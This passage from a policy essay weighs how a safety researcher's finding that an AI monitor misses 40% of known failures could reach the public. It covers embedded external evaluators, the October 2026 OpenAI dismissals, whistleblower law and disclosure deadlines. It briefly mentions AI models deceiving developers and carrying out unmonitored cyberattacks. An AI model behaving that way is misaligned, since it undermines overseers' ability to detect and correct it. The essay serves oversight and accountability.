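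If the employee's account is right, the Gemini paper is a real instance of the embarrassment variant. The complaints about OpenAI are milder, but a handful of accounts from each company isn't enough to show that having a charity in control is the reason.

### Researchers as a check on the company

A company that reports on itself chooses which figures to include. People outside it can't ask for a miss rate if they don't know that someone measured it, but the researcher does know. If she were free to publish, the company would have a reason to include the figure in its own report, since she could release it anyway. Her freedom to publish could therefore work as a check even if she never used it.

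This is a good argument for some independent check, but researchers are an imperfect one. Many own stock in the company and hope for promotion there. They can also be wrong. If the study's 500 failures were much harder to spot than those the monitor usually has to detect, the 40% figure would frighten customers needlessly, and an internal reviewer might have caught the mistake.

Freedom to publish also does not guarantee full reporting. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits found in 2014 that social scientists never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the experiments in the sample that found no effect, though nobody had stopped them. Researchers would probably be more likely to write up a finding that a monitor is broken, because in safety research the failure is the interesting result.

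The company's best reply is that somebody else can do the checking, with the same access and no career to protect.

### The pledges of employee-level access

Until recently, outside assessors had little more freedom to publish than employees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the contract excerpts it printed, an assessor's own results from an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. Several developers set similar terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They let METR examine their most capable internal models, but METR could disclose only the non-public facts they approved.

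Anthropic and OpenAI offered outside evaluators more access after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same level of access as an employee. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on September 12.

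Ten days later OpenAI published principles for this kind of work. The principles would give developers time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and would let developers ask for redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

An assessor with an employee's access could run the monitor on known failures, count the misses and publish the result without needing permission from the researcher's manager. That would largely answer the argument that only researchers can check the company. But an assessor who is there for a few months depends on employees to point out problems, and employees have to know what they are allowed to say.

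### The dismissals of October 2026

Three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 1, the company said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

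The three gave their account a week later in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed.

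Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

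OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In the statement, it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said the three had broken clear policies. It didn't say publicly what information they had shared or which policies they had broken.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company with a duty to disclose information to the public may still discipline someone who passes on passwords, customer data or unreleased designs, and OpenAI may have had a similar reason that it couldn't explain without making matters worse. The three may equally have done what their managers expected until the managers changed their minds. Both accounts could be partly true if the written policy was strict and nobody had been following it.

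The dispute was not about a paper, and METR had already published its report on the attack in late August, so the dismissals didn't keep those findings from the public. But they could weaken the company's reply that outside assessors can do the checking. If employees think that a badly judged message to an assessor could get them fired, they will tell assessors less, so assessors will find less.

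### What the November agreements allow

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, under terms that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

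Transluce's visit is shorter. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks, beginning in early December, reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment and keeps editorial control over its report, though OpenAI may request redactions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, the Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release, will receive the full findings.

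METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. The two have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which would be the closest match to the test case. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some of what it learns.

Critics replied that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes (*Apollo Says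 OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to begin it, but should also say plainly that it doesn't keep Altman's pledge. That seems right. The publication terms are better than those of 2025, when an assessor needed OpenAI's approval to publish a paper. The limits on access are harder to defend, because they also limit what an assessor can learn and publish.

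Suppose the researcher in the test case wanted Apollo to know about her blocked paper. If OpenAI had not approved her in advance as a contact, Apollo would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. To publish her 40% figure, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or the monitor and a set of known failures to repeat the test. If it repeated the test and got the same result, OpenAI could have the examples cut but couldn't object to the miss rate merely because it was bad. The finding could reach the public this way, but it would take months and need the company's cooperation at nearly every step.

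### Blocking someone else from giving the warning

Another argument for a right to publish is that someone who fails in a duty to warn may not stop another person from giving the warning. This argument doesn't depend on researchers being the best check.

A California court accepted a version of this in *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983). A man was in danger in a saloon, and another customer ran to a bar across the road and asked the bartender to call the police or let him use the telephone. The bartender refused both, and the man in danger was shot dead. The court let the victim's child sue the bar's owner. It accepted that the law doesn't generally make people rescue strangers, but held that the bartender had a duty to make the call or let the customer make it.

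The case is a good model for the monitor. The bar owned the telephone, just as the company owns the study, but ownership didn't justify refusing both requests. If the company already owes its customers a warning, its position is worse than the bartender's, because the bartender had no such duty before the customer came in.

The company can answer that the bartender could have met his duty by making the call himself. Likewise, a company that tells its customers the miss rate has obstructed nobody, so this argument gives the researcher no right to publish anything more. The court also stressed how easily the bartender could have helped, whereas a paper could drive away a company's customers or reveal a design. Both points limit the argument but don't defeat it. The researcher's confidentiality agreement is still a poor excuse for a company that won't warn its customers or let her warn them.

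### What the companies have told their own staff

OpenAI and Anthropic have also made statements directly to researchers. If either company promised a researcher freedom to publish, she would have a claim of her own. But OpenAI only encouraged publication in its 2015 announcement, and Anthropic's 2024 promise about non-disparagement agreements left confidentiality duties in place.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has since set out more exactly what its staff may do. Anyone who works for the company may report a concern to an outside authority, such as a regulator or Congress, without telling OpenAI first, and the company promises not to retaliate. The policy lists weaknesses in monitoring among its examples of AI safety concerns, so the researcher's finding qualifies. But it also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and a customer, a journal and METR are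 all third parties, not public authorities.

Inside the company, she could take her concern to the compliance team, anonymously if she wished. The team would ask whether the right people had made the decision with enough information, and could refer the matter to the Safety and Security Committee. This might get the monitor repaired, but it wouldn't overturn a refusal to publish that the right people had made with enough information.

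The policy's appendix for the European Union describes something closer to a right to go public. EU law may protect someone who discloses a concern to the media or civil society if they had already reported it and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also protect them if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may conceal or destroy evidence. These protections cover suspected breaches of EU law, not research findings in general. Still, a researcher in one of OpenAI's larger European offices could have a legal defence for going public that a colleague in San Francisco lacks.

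### What SB 53 lets an employee say

California's SB 53 protects some employees even if their contracts forbid them to speak. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not prevent a "covered employee" from making a report, or punish one for doing so, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague authorized to investigate.

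Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher would probably be one, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the definition unclear in borderline cases. According to its analysis, all employees are protected when they report a violation of the law, but only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Contractors have neither protection because legislators removed them from the bill, as the California Assembly analysis notes.

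The researcher's grounds for reporting also depend on which failures the monitor misses. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as a possible source of catastrophic risk. If the 200 missed failures included attempts to hack into other systems, and the resulting damage could be large enough, she could report the finding as a danger. If they were mostly wrong orders and deleted files, she would need to show that the company had broken a rule, for example by departing from its own safety framework.

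Employees also get a way to report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. A director the employee has accused of wrongdoing doesn't get the summary, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. This partly solves a problem at both companies, where a manager could refuse a paper without the board hearing of it.

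The law does not include customers, journalists, other researchers or outside assessors among the people an employee may tell, so it would not obviously have protected Korbak's messages to METR. The attorney general doesn't have to act on a report, and California's public records law doesn't give outsiders access to the report.

Whistleblower protection and a right to publish can't replace each other. An attorney general can demand documents and sue, which a journal can't do. But the attorney general's lawyers are poorly placed to judge whether 500 known failures were a fair sample, and other developers can't test their own monitors with a method kept in a confidential file.

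### The remedies compared

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The office will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A poor test result is not an incident, so the office might hear about the monitor only after a failure caused harm.

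| Remedy | Who decides what comes out | Who learns | How fast | Argument that best supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to customers | Company | Customers | Days | Duty not to mislead, or reliance |
| Company's own technical report | Company | Public and other developers | Weeks to a year | Promissory |
| Incident report to California | Company, within legal definitions | State office, then the public in summary | 24 hours to 15 days for the state | None needed, since a statute requires it |
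| Employee's report under SB 53 | Employee | Officials or the company's own leaders | At once, but action may take months | None needed, since a statute protects it |
| Embedded assessor | Assessor, after redactions | Public and, for Transluce's full findings, OpenAI's safety committee | Months | Quasi-fiduciary, which calls for an independent judge |
| Researcher may publish if the company stays silent | Researcher, after a deadline | Public | About three months | Duty to disclose, plus the ban on obstruction |
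| Researcher may always publish | Researcher | Public, including attackers | When the paper is ready | A promise to researchers, which neither company has made |

The right to publish after a deadline fits the arguments best. It leaves the company free to choose how to tell people, and it takes effect only if the company tells nobody. Security researchers follow a similar rule. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

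An employee differs from a Project Zero researcher because the company gave her access to the monitor in confidence, which is a reason to give the company more protection than a software maker gets. The deadline could pause if the company persuaded an independent reviewer that publication would be dangerous. The reviewer could consider reasons based on the company's mission as well as ordinary security reasons. Even with this protection, a company that feared the deadline might give its most sensitive studies to the people least likely to publish them, or not commission them at all.

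In the embarrassment variant, the company would have 90 days to release the 40% figure itself. If it did so, and included enough of the method for an assessor to repeat the test, it would have given its customers what it owed them and could still refuse to let the researcher publish her paper. She would have lost a publication, and her only grounds for complaint would be what the company told her when she joined.
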